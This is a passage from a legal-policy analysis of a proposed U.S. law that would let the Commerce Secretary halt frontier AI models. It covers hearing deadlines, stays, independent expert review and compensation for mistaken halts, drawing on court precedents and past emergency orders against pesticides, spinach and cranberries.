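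In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a statute under which a suspended bank official could wait up to 90 days for a decision. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can suspend an official whom prosecutors have charged with a serious crime of dishonesty. The statute gave the agency 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. In January 1987 the FDIC suspended the president of a small Iowa bank, whom a grand jury had indicted the month before for making false statements to the agency. His lawyer asked for an immediate hearing, and the FDIC scheduled one for 19 days later. The banker sued before it took place, arguing that the statute did not guarantee a prompt enough decision.

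A unanimous Court ruled against the banker. Justice Stevens reasoned that the banker himself had an interest in the FDIC not deciding too hastily. The indictment had already damaged his reputation, so the suspension probably did little further harm. And because a grand jury had found probable cause, the suspension was unlikely to be baseless.

A hearing under the FRONTIER Act would be faster, since the Secretary has 30 days from the request. But two of the reasons in *Mallen* would not apply to a model halt, because nobody outside the department would have examined the evidence against the developer and the order itself would do most of the damage. The danger, however, would be far greater than that from the failure of one Iowa bank. Under *Mathews*, the dispute would probably centre on the risk of a mistake. The developer sees the Secretary's evidence, which reduces that risk, but the Secretary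 also decides the case or picks the person who runs the hearing. Courts would probably accept 45 days as long as the Secretary held the hearing on time.

A Secretary who ignored the request would have a much weaker case. The order would lapse on day 45 with no hearing and no ruling. This is close to what happened in *Barchi*, but the suspension would be three times as long. A developer probably couldn't win by challenging the law in advance because a Secretary might do this. The Iowa banker had also complained that the statute did not guarantee him live witnesses, and the Court replied that an official's power to be unfair in a hypothetical case does not make a law unconstitutional.

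The claim is stronger once the Secretary misses the deadline, but by then only 5 to 15 days of the order remain, depending on when the developer asked for the hearing. If the order lapsed before a court ruled, the developer could argue, as Sloan did, that such orders are too short for a court ever to review.

### Can Congress forbid a stay?

In 1942 Congress let a federal Price Administrator set maximum prices to hold down wartime inflation. A seller who objected had 60 days to protest to the Administrator, and could then go to a special Emergency Court of Appeals and from there to the Supreme Court. No court could suspend a price rule in the meantime. Albert Yakus, a New England meat dealer, sold wholesale cuts of beef above the limit without having protested, and a jury convicted him.

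In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both the conviction and the ban on stays. It reasoned that even someone facing irreparable harm has no right to an injunction while a case is pending, so Congress can settle by statute what a judge would otherwise decide case by case. Sellers could challenge a price rule without breaking it, and the law did not force them to keep selling at a loss. If Congress can ban stays altogether, it can presumably allow them only when an order is unlawful, as section 8 does for final orders.

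*Yakus* gives less support to the provisional order. A developer may never get a ruling if the order against it lapses, whereas a meat dealer who protested could eventually reach a court. The price rules also covered a whole trade under a temporary statute during a world war, while a model halt would apply to one company under a permanent statute.

Justice Rutledge dissented. According to EBSCO's reference article *Yakus v. United States*, he accepted that Congress could limit the role of the courts, but thought that any court it did involve must be free to judge whether the law was constitutional. Section 8 partly meets his objection by allowing constitutional claims at any time.

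The majority left open whether the government can convict someone who breaks a rule while diligently challenging it through the official procedure. A developer's executive who kept a model running on day 20, with a hearing request pending and no court able to review the order, would be in roughly that position and could face up to ten years in prison.

### When is it worth keeping a halt in force?

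Suppose a judge could decide on a stay simply by comparing expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that the halt would prevent, *c* the cost of the halt per day and *T* the number of days until a ruling. Keeping the halt in force is worthwhile when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*cT*

The left side is the expected harm avoided, and the right side is the expected cost of halting a safe model. The break-even value of *p* is *cT* / (*H* + *cT*).

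For *c*, take Anthropic's revenue of about $185 million a day. A 45-day halt of everything it sells would then cost $8.3 billion. If the danger is $1 billion of damage, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the judge should keep the halt in force only if the danger is at least 89% likely to be real. If the danger is $100 billion, 8% is enough. The answer also depends heavily on how quickly the court rules:

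| Days to a ruling | Cost of the halt | Break-even *p* if *H* is $1 billion | If *H* is $10 billion | If *H* is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.9 billion | 48% | 8% | 1% |
| 17 | $3.1 billion | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| 45 | $8.3 billion | 89% | 45% | 8% |
| 135 | $25.0 billion | 96% | 71% | 20% |

Judge Lin took 17 days to rule on Anthropic's first challenge to the Pentagon. A court that could rule in five days would let the government act on considerably weaker evidence without increasing the expected loss. Fast court review therefore makes an emergency order easier to justify, although critics often treat review as an obstacle to such orders.

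*H* covers only the harm that the halt prevents before the ruling. A flaw in a hosted service might cause $100 billion of damage over several years, but perhaps only a tenth of that in the next 45 days, so the $10 billion column would apply. If the developer is about to publish a model's weights, a ruling in six weeks would come too late to prevent any of the harm, so *H* is the whole future harm. The calculation therefore supports much stricter rules on stays when a halt blocks the release of weights than when it suspends a hosted service.

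The formula also assumes that a halt costs nothing if the danger turns out to be real. This favors the government too much, because customers with harmless uses lose the service either way. If the cost counts in both cases, the condition becomes *pH* > *cT*. A 45-day halt of the whole company would then never be worthwhile for a $1 billion danger, even a certain one, but it would still be worthwhile for a $100 billion danger with a probability above about 8%.

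Narrowing the order changes the result more than any of these adjustments. If an order affected only a tenth of the company's revenue, 45 days would cost $0.8 billion. The break-even chance would fall to 45% for a $1 billion danger and below 1% for a $100 billion one. Congress therefore has good reason to require the narrowest order that would work.

### Why revenue is a crude measure

A developer's revenue is easy to look up, but it can overstate what society loses from a halt. Many customers would switch to a rival's model, so much of the money would go to rivals. The developer would also save some running costs and could use its computers for other work. One model also rarely brings in all of a company's revenue.

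Revenue understates the loss in other ways, none of which would show up in the developer's accounts. A hospital or software company may get far more value from a model than it pays for it, and might need weeks to switch its systems to another. Some customers never return. Security teams lose a tool while attackers keep theirs, as Hugging Face found when the safeguards on Anthropic's models hindered its investigation.

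Harm to people is also hard to put into dollars. US agencies generally value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so the 51 deaths that would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold come to more than half a billion dollars, or about three days of Anthropic's revenue. Few people would want the government to let a weapon-making model run for the sake of three days' sales, which suggests that the method leaves out some of the harm, probably including the fear and disorder that follow an attack.

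The calculation is most useful for seeing which assumptions matter. A judge couldn't apply it directly. Under *Nken*, the judge considers whether the challenger will probably win, which is different from whether the model is safe. A court might find an order unlawful because the Secretary skipped a step, even though the danger was real. Under section 8, the judge may weigh the costs only if the order is unlawful.

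### Should filing a lawsuit suspend the order?

An automatic stay would spare the developer any loss while a court examined a possibly baseless order, and the government would have to move quickly to get the order back in force. This protection would matter most if the Secretary held a grudge against the developer. It would also weaken the pressure to settle. Anthropic accepted conditions about future models to get Fable 5 back, and it would have had far less reason to agree if it could have suspended the order by filing papers.

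If filing a lawsuit automatically paused the order, every developer would file within hours, because filing would cost almost nothing compared with a day's revenue. The order would then bind only companies that chose not to sue, and a developer could publish its weights before a judge had looked at the case.

On balance, the FRONTIER Act seems right to reject an automatic stay. The argument for one supports only some outside check during the first six weeks, which Congress could provide in other ways. Aviation law automatically suspends an order against a pilot's certificate unless the FAA declares an emergency. Under the same rule, no model halt would be stayed, because section 8 applies only to emergencies and a Secretary would declare one every time.

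The federal courts' rule for temporary restraining orders may be a better template. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it lapses within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once, for the same period. Congress could similarly let the Secretary halt a model immediately, which Anthropic's draft would not, and require a judge's approval by day 14 for the halt to continue. The government would have two weeks to prepare its evidence, and would have to present it in court even if the developer was afraid to sue.

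The main objection is that two weeks may not be enough to understand a new model. But the judge could approve the order for another month on preliminary evidence, which would give the government roughly the 45 days it has under the July text.

### A 135-day order and a 153-day model

A provisional order followed by one final order can last 135 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, 153 days later. If the FRONTIER Act had been law and Lutnick had used all 135 days from 12 June, Fable 5 would have returned on 25 October, about two weeks before Fable 5.2 replaced it. One renewal would have kept Fable 5 halted until after its successor's release.

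A company in that position would gain little from winning its case in the fourth month. It might still want a ruling to deter the next order, much as Michigan wanted one over the Campbell plant. But unlike the plant, a model will probably be obsolete by the time the courts finish.

A halt could also delay the successor, because an order normally covers later models that the developer trains using the halted one. A developer could then lose two generations of products to one order. It might instead train the successor without the halted model, which would be slower but would let a company with a safe successor move on from the dispute.

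The same pace can help the government. If a court struck down an order after the successor's release, officials would have lost the case but kept the model off the market for most of its useful life. They would have little incentive to speed up the litigation, so a fixed deadline matters more than a duty on the court to "expedite". Congress could require a ruling on the stay within 10 days and on the whole case within 45. If the court missed the 45-day deadline, the final order could lapse unless the judge gave reasons for extending it.

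### Secret evidence and judges without engineers

The government will sometimes have evidence that it doesn't want to show the developer. An intelligence agency may have learned that a hostile group is using the model, and revealing how it knows could expose a source. A rival company may have reported a flaw in the model. The evidence may itself be dangerous, such as a working method for getting weapon instructions out of the model.

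The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the developer a right to see "all information" behind a provisional order. It has no exception for classified material, although it allows a classified annex for Congress. A Secretary could comply by relying only on evidence the developer may see, but the case for the order might then look weaker than it was. Or officials might issue the order on the open evidence while privately believing something else, and the developer would then be responding to a case that wasn't their real one.

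Federal judges can read classified documents privately, but then nobody with an interest in finding mistakes has read them. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance warrants in secret, had the same problem. In 2015 Congress required it to keep a list of outside advisers with security clearances, including technical experts, whom it could ask to argue against the government or explain the technology. A court that reviewed model halts could use a similar list. The developer could also name a few lawyers and engineers for clearance in advance, since clearing them after the order arrived would take too long.

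Keeping review methods secret is a separate problem from keeping facts secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, notes that as of mid-October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not even know which models it covered. A developer can hardly argue that officials misapplied a test it has never seen. Secret methods would also let the Secretary skip the technical assessment that section 8 otherwise requires. Congress could remove that incentive for secrecy by barring final orders until the methods are published.

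Judges might struggle to evaluate a dispute about a model's abilities even with every document in front of them, because they have law clerks but no engineers. They can appoint an independent expert, although a court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the evidence the agency had, so the expert could explain that evidence but not add much to it. Under the deferential test in section 8, a judge who couldn't tell which side's experiments were better would tend to uphold the order, and the developer would have had a hearing without anyone really checking the science.

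### A fast expert panel

Congress could borrow from aviation by combining the NTSB's five-day ruling on emergencies with outside engineering checks like those on the 737 MAX. A standing panel of technical experts from outside the Commerce Department would examine every provisional order in its first week.

The panel could not assume that the official's allegations were true, as the NTSB's judges did under the 2010 rules. That assumption can work for a pilot accused of flying drunk. But if a Secretary alleges that a model can help to build a weapon, assuming the allegation is true would decide the review in the Secretary's favor. The dispute is over whether it is true, so the panel would have to test the model.

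The two cases of 2026 show how far an expert panel could get in a week. In the Fable 5 dispute, three or four experts with the Amazon report could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with less capable models in a couple of days. Lutnick would then have had an independent answer by 17 June instead of negotiating until the end of the month. The panel probably could not have settled whether the bypass would lead to other, worse abilities.

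The panel would have been able to do much less with the Hugging Face attack, on which METR and Redwood reported 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In such cases it could say only whether the evidence so far supported a reasonable fear, and list tests to run in the remaining weeks. That would still be useful, because the final order would then have to address specific questions.

Finding the experts would be harder than writing the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a credible evaluator needs people who have worked at the leading laboratories, because hardly anyone else has the expertise. It therefore considers a revolving door close to unavoidable, and recommends conflict-of-interest firewalls and cooling-off periods for staff of CAISI, the government's evaluator. With roughly five leading developers, a panel reviewing one would have to exclude that developer's former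 employees and probably those of its closest rivals.

The government also cannot match the industry's pay, and the clearances and classified data-sharing arrangements needed for such work do not yet exist in usable form. A roster of perhaps 20 part-time members from universities, national laboratories and independent evaluators might be enough, since nobody expects many halts. They would need clearances, computing power and a standing right of access to the model before an emergency, because a panel that spent its first week arranging access would be too late to help.

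Congress would also have to decide what legal effect the panel's finding would have. If it were only advice, a Secretary could ignore it, although doing so would give a court a strong reason to call the order arbitrary. If the panel could end an order by itself, a few experts working for five days could release a dangerous model. A sensible compromise would be for an adverse finding to end the order after three days unless a judge extended it. A finding that supported the order would also help the government in court by giving the judge independent assurance, as the indictment did in *Mallen*.

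### When an agency's silence helps

A deemed denial helps only when a court is waiting for the agency to finish, as in the Campbell case or under the AI Kill Switch Act.

Adding a deemed denial to the FRONTIER Act's provisional hearing would achieve nothing, because no court could act on it, and it might hurt the developer. The Secretary can issue a final order only after deciding the hearing request. If silence counted as a decision, a Secretary could ignore the request for 30 days and then sign a 90-day final order. Under the July text, the provisional order lapses if the Secretary ignores the request, which is better for a developer that mainly wants its model back. A developer that wanted a judge to clear its name might prefer the final order.

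A deemed denial would be more useful for requests to lift a final order, where nothing happens if the Secretary misses the 14-day deadline. The developer would probably have to sue to get an answer before it could challenge that answer. If silence counted as a refusal on day 15, the developer could challenge the refusal on its merits immediately, with most of the 90 days left.

The drawback, as in the energy cases, is that the agency may have given no reasons for the court to review. Congress could address this by providing that if the Secretary misses the deadline, the court decides for itself, without deference, whether the danger remains.

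### When silence counts as approval

The opposite rule, deemed approval, treats a missed deadline as permission to go ahead. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) outlines a federal framework built around a stronger CAISI. Under the full plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces clause by clause, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

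Without the rule, an underfunded agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by failing to act, and nobody would have to defend that decision. A deadline also lets developers plan. The government already has less time for review than some officials wanted. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary testing gives it up to 30 days with a model before release, whereas earlier drafts allowed 90, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

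The institute objects that the safeguard would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Three developers releasing models in the same month could overwhelm CAISI, and all three models would go out untested. A developer might time a release for such a month, or answer the evaluators' questions slowly. The institute suggests a limited extension when CAISI misses the deadline, or funding that rises with the number of evaluations. Congress could also start the review period only when the developer had handed over everything the evaluators needed.

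Whether the government's failure to answer should count as approval depends mostly on whether the release can be undone. The government can still halt a hosted service running an untested model on the day the evaluation comes in, so deemed approval adds some days of risk. Once the developer publishes the weights, a halt can't recall the copies. A reasonable rule would let a developer that gets no answer open a hosted service, perhaps to a limited number of customers at first, but require an actual answer before it publishes the weights.

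The FRONTIER Act's provisional order includes a form of deemed approval, because a halted model returns on day 45 if the Secretary has not acted. The institute's objection applies here too. A department with few technical staff and several halts to handle at once could lose an order it had good reason to keep, and it could not issue another on the same facts. Allowing a judge to extend the provisional order once, for perhaps 15 days, would give an overworked department more time without letting it use delay as a tactic.

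## Compensation for a model halt

Faster review would shorten a mistaken halt but would not return the revenue the developer had already lost. Under current American law, the developer would probably have to bear that loss, even if everyone later agreed that its model was safe.

### When stopping a danger is free

The Fifth Amendment requires payment for a taking, but courts have long let governments stop harmful uses of property without paying. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), a Virginia official ordered a landowner to cut down a large number of ornamental red cedars because they hosted cedar rust, a fungus that ruins nearby apple trees. A state court allowed the owner $100 for the cost of felling the cedars but nothing for their value. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order, reasoning that the state had to choose between the two kinds of tree and could save the one worth more to the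 public.

The cedar owner had done nothing wrong and still lost, so a developer could not win payment merely by showing that it had been careful. A developer would have a better argument if its model had never been dangerous, since nobody seriously doubted that cedar rust harmed orchards.

A model halt is also temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners sought payment because a planning agency had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. They argued that a ban on all use is automatically a taking for as long as it lasts. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that judges must weigh how much the owner lost, whether the owner had invested with a reasonable expectation of being allowed to proceed, and what kind of action the government took. It added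 that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

A 45-day halt looks short by comparison. The developer's best answer is that a model goes out of date during a halt, whereas land recovers its value when a ban ends. Fable 5 had a successor after 153 days. If a model's commercial life is that short, a 45-day halt would take up about 29% of it, and a full 135 days would take up 88%. The government would reply that judges normally consider the owner's property as a whole, and that a large developer still has other models to sell.

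The other two questions are harder for the developer. AI companies have warned for years that their models could become dangerous, and anyone who trained a model after Congress passed a halting law would know the risk of a halt. Judges are also reluctant to require payment for safety measures. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the owner of a New Jersey flea market. The local borough had closed the market for five months because of unexploded munitions, which came from an old Army testing site and had not been put there by the owner.

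A developer would probably have its best chance of compensation after a long run of renewed orders against a harmless model that brought in most of its revenue.

### Suing over a mistake

A claim for a taking normally assumes that the government had authority to act, so a company that persuaded a judge that the Commerce Secretary had exceeded the statute in ordering a halt might weaken its own case for payment. In 2024 a federal appeals court relaxed this rule for landlords affected by the pandemic ban on evictions, letting them pursue payment even though the agency had lacked the power to impose the ban.

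The developer would also have to seek compensation in a different court. Large takings claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which cannot accept one if the claimant already has a suit pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts. A developer that had challenged the order in Washington would generally have to finish that case before filing a compensation claim.

Ordinary damages are even harder to get, because nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges cancel an order but not award damages for it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many suits over officials' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement and claims arising from misrepresentation or interference with contracts. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Mizokami v. United States* (1969) describes an earlier case in which federal agents wrongly told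 a man that his cattle were diseased. He sold them at a loss and could not recover the money. A Secretary who wrongly declared a model dangerous would presumably have the same protection.

Congress could create a right to payment, but none of the 2026 bills appears to do so. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, contains no payment clause. If officials halted a model without following Section 8 at all, the developer could ask only for an injunction or a declaration that the action was unlawful.

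### Spinach and cranberries

The Mizokami family of Blanca, Colorado, were the country's largest growers of summer spinach. On 10 August 1962 FDA told one of their customers that two carloads contained heptachlor, a pesticide it did not allow on spinach in any amount. The growers said they had never used it. They sent samples to an independent laboratory and to heptachlor's inventor, and both found none. FDA then ran a more sensitive test and admitted its error on 24 September, 45 days after the accusation. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could also last up to 45 days.

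By then the news had spread through the produce trade, and the family had ploughed under 335 acres of good spinach. They could not sue under the ordinary rules, so in 1964 Congress passed a private law that let this one family bring a case. The Justice Department and the Department of Health, Education and Welfare had both opposed it. The family claimed about $544,000, and in 1969 the court awarded them $301,974.33:

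| Loss | Award |
|---|---|
| Spinach ploughed under | $227,399.64 |
| Lower prices in the rest of 1962 | $49,904.65 |
| Lower prices in early 1963 | $4,557.60 |
| Colorado lawyer | $7,301.35 |
| Travel, telephone, testing and other expenses | $12,811.09 |

The last line includes $1,591.30 for the condemned spinach and its storage. Nearly all the money was for spinach that FDA had never condemned but that buyers rejected or would take only at a lower price. A rule that paid only for seized goods would have given the family about half a percent of what they received. Their broker lost $5,437.06 on spinach he could not sell and got nothing, because the private law covered only the growers' losses and there was no evidence that they owed him the money.

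The cranberry growers had also lost sales because buyers were frightened. On 9 November 1959 Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, announced that a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats might have contaminated berries from Washington and Oregon. The FDA "urged" a stop to sales until the industry could separate the contaminated berries, according to the text in Constable's *Cranberry Scare of 1959* (1994). The request covered two states, but shoppers avoided cranberries generally. By mid-November, sales of fresh cranberries were 63% lower than a year earlier and sales of canned ones were 73% lower, Little reports for History.com.

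Time's *Cranberries Redeemed* reports that the alarm left 66% of the 1959 cranberry crop unsold. The government promised growers $10 million in the spring of 1960 and eventually spent more than $8 million. It paid only for uncontaminated berries, and the growers had no legal right to the money. They probably got it partly because the scare had come just before Thanksgiving and 1960 was an election year.

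### The pesticide indemnity

In 1972 Congress created a standing right to payment for one kind of emergency order. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspended a pesticide and then cancelled its registration, it had to compensate anyone left holding stocks, including the manufacturer. Farmers and dealers can hold very large stocks before the growing season, so a sudden ban could cause them heavy losses.

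Ferguson and Gray (1989), in *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, explain that the cost soon became a problem. Claims over two pesticides came to more than $30 million, half of the pesticide programme's annual budget, although most of the money eventually came from elsewhere in government. EPA expected to pay up to $40 million for claims over a third, dinoseb. It also had to dispose of the banned stocks of all three, at an estimated cost of more than $195 million.

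Congress narrowed the right in October 1988. Members objected that taxpayers were reimbursing companies for dangerous products, which the government did for no other industry. Some also feared that having to pay would discourage EPA from banning pesticides.

The current law, the U.S. Code's *§ 136m. Indemnities*, still gives farmers and other end users an automatic right to payment. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, the Treasury's standing account for claims against the government, not from EPA's budget. Manufacturers get paid only if Congress specifically appropriates the money. A seller must refund the dealers it supplied unless it warned them in writing that it would not, and the government pays a dealer only if a seller that owed a refund is insolvent.

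The payment covers the cost of the pesticide, up to its market value. After EPA suspended the weedkiller DCPA in August 2024 because of the risk to unborn babies, the manufacturer refunded customers for unopened stock. EPA deducts those refunds from any claim, and it pays nothing for crops lost because farmers could not use the product.

The law provides payment only if EPA goes on to cancel the pesticide. A farmer whose pesticide EPA suspended by mistake and later allowed back would get nothing, however much they lost that season. This is nearly the reverse of *Mizokami*, in which growers were compensated for the government's mistake.

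### What a 45-day claim might come to

The stay calculation put the cost of halting everything Anthropic sells for 45 days at $8.3 billion. A realistic claim would be much smaller. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it kept all its other models available, and some customers presumably went back to an older one. The company would also have saved the cost of running the halted models. The *Mizokami* court similarly subtracted 53 cents a bushel for harvesting the family didn't have to do.

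The percentages below are only illustrative:

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| All revenue for 45 days | $8.3 billion |
| Count only the halted model, at 40% of revenue | $3.3 billion |
| Deduct half, for spending that moves to the developer's older models | $1.7 billion |
| Deduct 40% of the rest, for computing and other costs saved | $1.0 billion |

So the claim might be about an eighth of the upper bound. A developer could also claim for customers who never came back, as the Mizokamis did for their 1963 prices, but it would need evidence of what it would otherwise have sold. The family had average prices from the years on either side, whereas Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Dujmovic, an investment columnist, notes in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in mid-May to over $65 billion at the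 end of July. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the halt, because the first predates the model.

Compensation should probably not cover falls in share value. They would be hard to measure, and in this case they may have been small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the order barely changed its central estimate of Anthropic's value, about $1.1 trillion.

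### Four ways to allocate the loss

With **no payment**, the developer bears the $1 billion. That is about 1.5% of $65 billion in annual revenue, so a company of Anthropic's size would survive, but a start-up with only one model might not. The rule is simple and lets an official decide based only on the danger. But the government also pays nothing for a mistaken order, which helps an official who wants to use the order as a bargaining tool.

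**Payment only if the order proves unfounded** sounds fairer, but its effect depends on what "unfounded" means. On the earlier figures, an official could be right to halt a model for 45 days because of an 8% chance of $100 billion in damage. About eleven of every twelve models halted at that level of risk would turn out to be safe. If "unfounded" meant only that the model turned out to be safe, the Treasury would pay after most of the halts that officials had been right to order. Taxpayers might accept this, since payment moves the loss without adding to it, but Congress probably would not.

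A narrower rule would provide compensation only if the evidence at the time did not justify the order. Payments would then be rare, but someone independent would have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can lapse without a judge reviewing it, and a Secretary might sign a weak final order just to avoid conceding that the provisional one was a mistake. The expert panel proposed earlier could make that decision in the first week. Preliminary injunctions offer a rough precedent. A private party that wins one normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the court should not have granted it, but the federal government is exempt.

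**Recovery from customers** works on the grid because households have little choice of supplier. A halted developer could not add a charge to a service its customers had lost, and those customers could move to a rival. The nearest equivalent is a levy on all frontier developers. Rivals would have some reason to contribute because they would have gained some of the halted company's customers. But careful developers would also be subsidising careless ones, a problem similar to one that federal deposit insurance addresses by charging riskier banks more.

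**Payment by the developer to its customers**, like Boeing's payments to airlines, would add refunds to the developer's own loss. That is reasonable if the developer hid a flaw, but harsh if the official who ordered the halt was wrong. The refunds might be small. A subscriber paying $20 a month would get back $30 for 45 days, and a business that pays for each request has little to reclaim except unused credit.

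The best combination is probably no payment to the developer when the evidence justified the halt, lost profit up to a cap when an independent body finds that the evidence did not, and refunds to customers in either case. For a small developer, the cap should be high enough to keep it in business.

### Would payment make officials too slow?

The pesticide programme gives some support to the fear that paying compensation discourages regulators from acting. In 1987 Representative Synar complained that spending on the disposal of one banned pesticide was compromising EPA's work on suspending others. But this was mainly a budget problem, and EPA suspended dinoseb in 1986 despite its experience with the earlier bans. Paying from the Judgment Fund removes most of the pressure on the agency, but also any financial reason to be careful, so a halting law should require the Secretary to explain each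 payment publicly.

Farmers who accept an indemnity have to waive any future claim over the suspension. A Secretary could abuse a similar rule by offering to lift an order if the developer waived its right to payment, so Congress would need to forbid such offers. Anthropic might well have signed such a waiver to get Fable 5 back.

### Would its absence make developers hide evidence?

The threat of a halt already gives developers a reason not to report a dangerous flaw, and that reason is stronger if they must bear a $1 billion loss. Fortune (2026) reports an analyst's concern that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it fears losing billions to a similar order. That hesitation might be good for safety, unlike hesitation to report a flaw.

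Financial incentives do not fully determine whether safety problems come to light, though. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record quarterly profit, according to Fortune, but Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5 still reached the White House. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack without any promise of payment, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and someone might have traced it to OpenAI.

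Two older schemes link payment to early reporting. Under the pesticide law, a manufacturer gets no payment if it knew facts showing that its product did not qualify for registration and kept producing it without telling EPA in time. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the Department of Agriculture pays for birds it orders the farmer to destroy but generally not for those that have already died, so farmers lose money for each day they delay reporting.

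Congress could similarly pay a share of the loss, perhaps half, when the developer itself reported the danger within a few days, even if the halt was fully justified. A developer that concealed the danger would get nothing. A company might report a trivial flaw in an unpopular model to collect the money, but paying only for proven lost profit would reduce that risk, because an unpopular model earns little. Voters may also dislike paying a company that built something dangerous, and that objection turned Congress against the pesticide scheme. Shorter halts for developers that report early would give them some of the same incentive without a payment.

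### Customers

A halted model's customers usually have the weakest claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the contract, even though the requisition had made it worthless.

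This would be a serious obstacle for Legion LegalTech if it sought compensation for the Fable 5 order. Its complaint called the model "integral" to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company asked the court to set the order aside and did not sue Anthropic (The Next Web, 2026). The complaint argued that a company cannot regain competitive ground lost during a suspension, a loss that a refund of fees would not cover.

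Suing the developer would rarely work either. Standard terms for AI and cloud services generally let the provider suspend access when the law requires it. They also tend to exclude lost profits and cap the provider's total liability, often at a year's fees. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but few developers would accept open-ended liability for a government's actions.

Insurance leaves much the same gap. Business-interruption policies usually require physical damage to property, which is why most American businesses that claimed for pandemic closures lost in court. Some cyber policies cover the failure of an outside technology supplier, but they are typically written for attacks and accidental outages and may exclude government-ordered shutdowns. Insurers could sell cover for model halts, but they would struggle to price it with so few past cases, and a single order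 could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

Customers can protect themselves more cheaply by being ready to switch models. After the Fable 5 order, the law firm Steptoe advised clients not to let anything critical depend on a single model. That works for a business that uses a model to draft documents, but less well for a hospital that has tested and approved one system.

The Secretary could limit the harm by writing the order to give users time to adjust. EPA may allow a reasonable time to use up a banned pesticide, which reduces what the government owes. Califano gave phenformin patients 90 days to change treatment. An order halting a hosted model could let existing customers keep access for a week or two, with the dangerous functions switched off and the developer monitoring their use. If the danger was too urgent for that, the order could at least let them retrieve their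 data and work.
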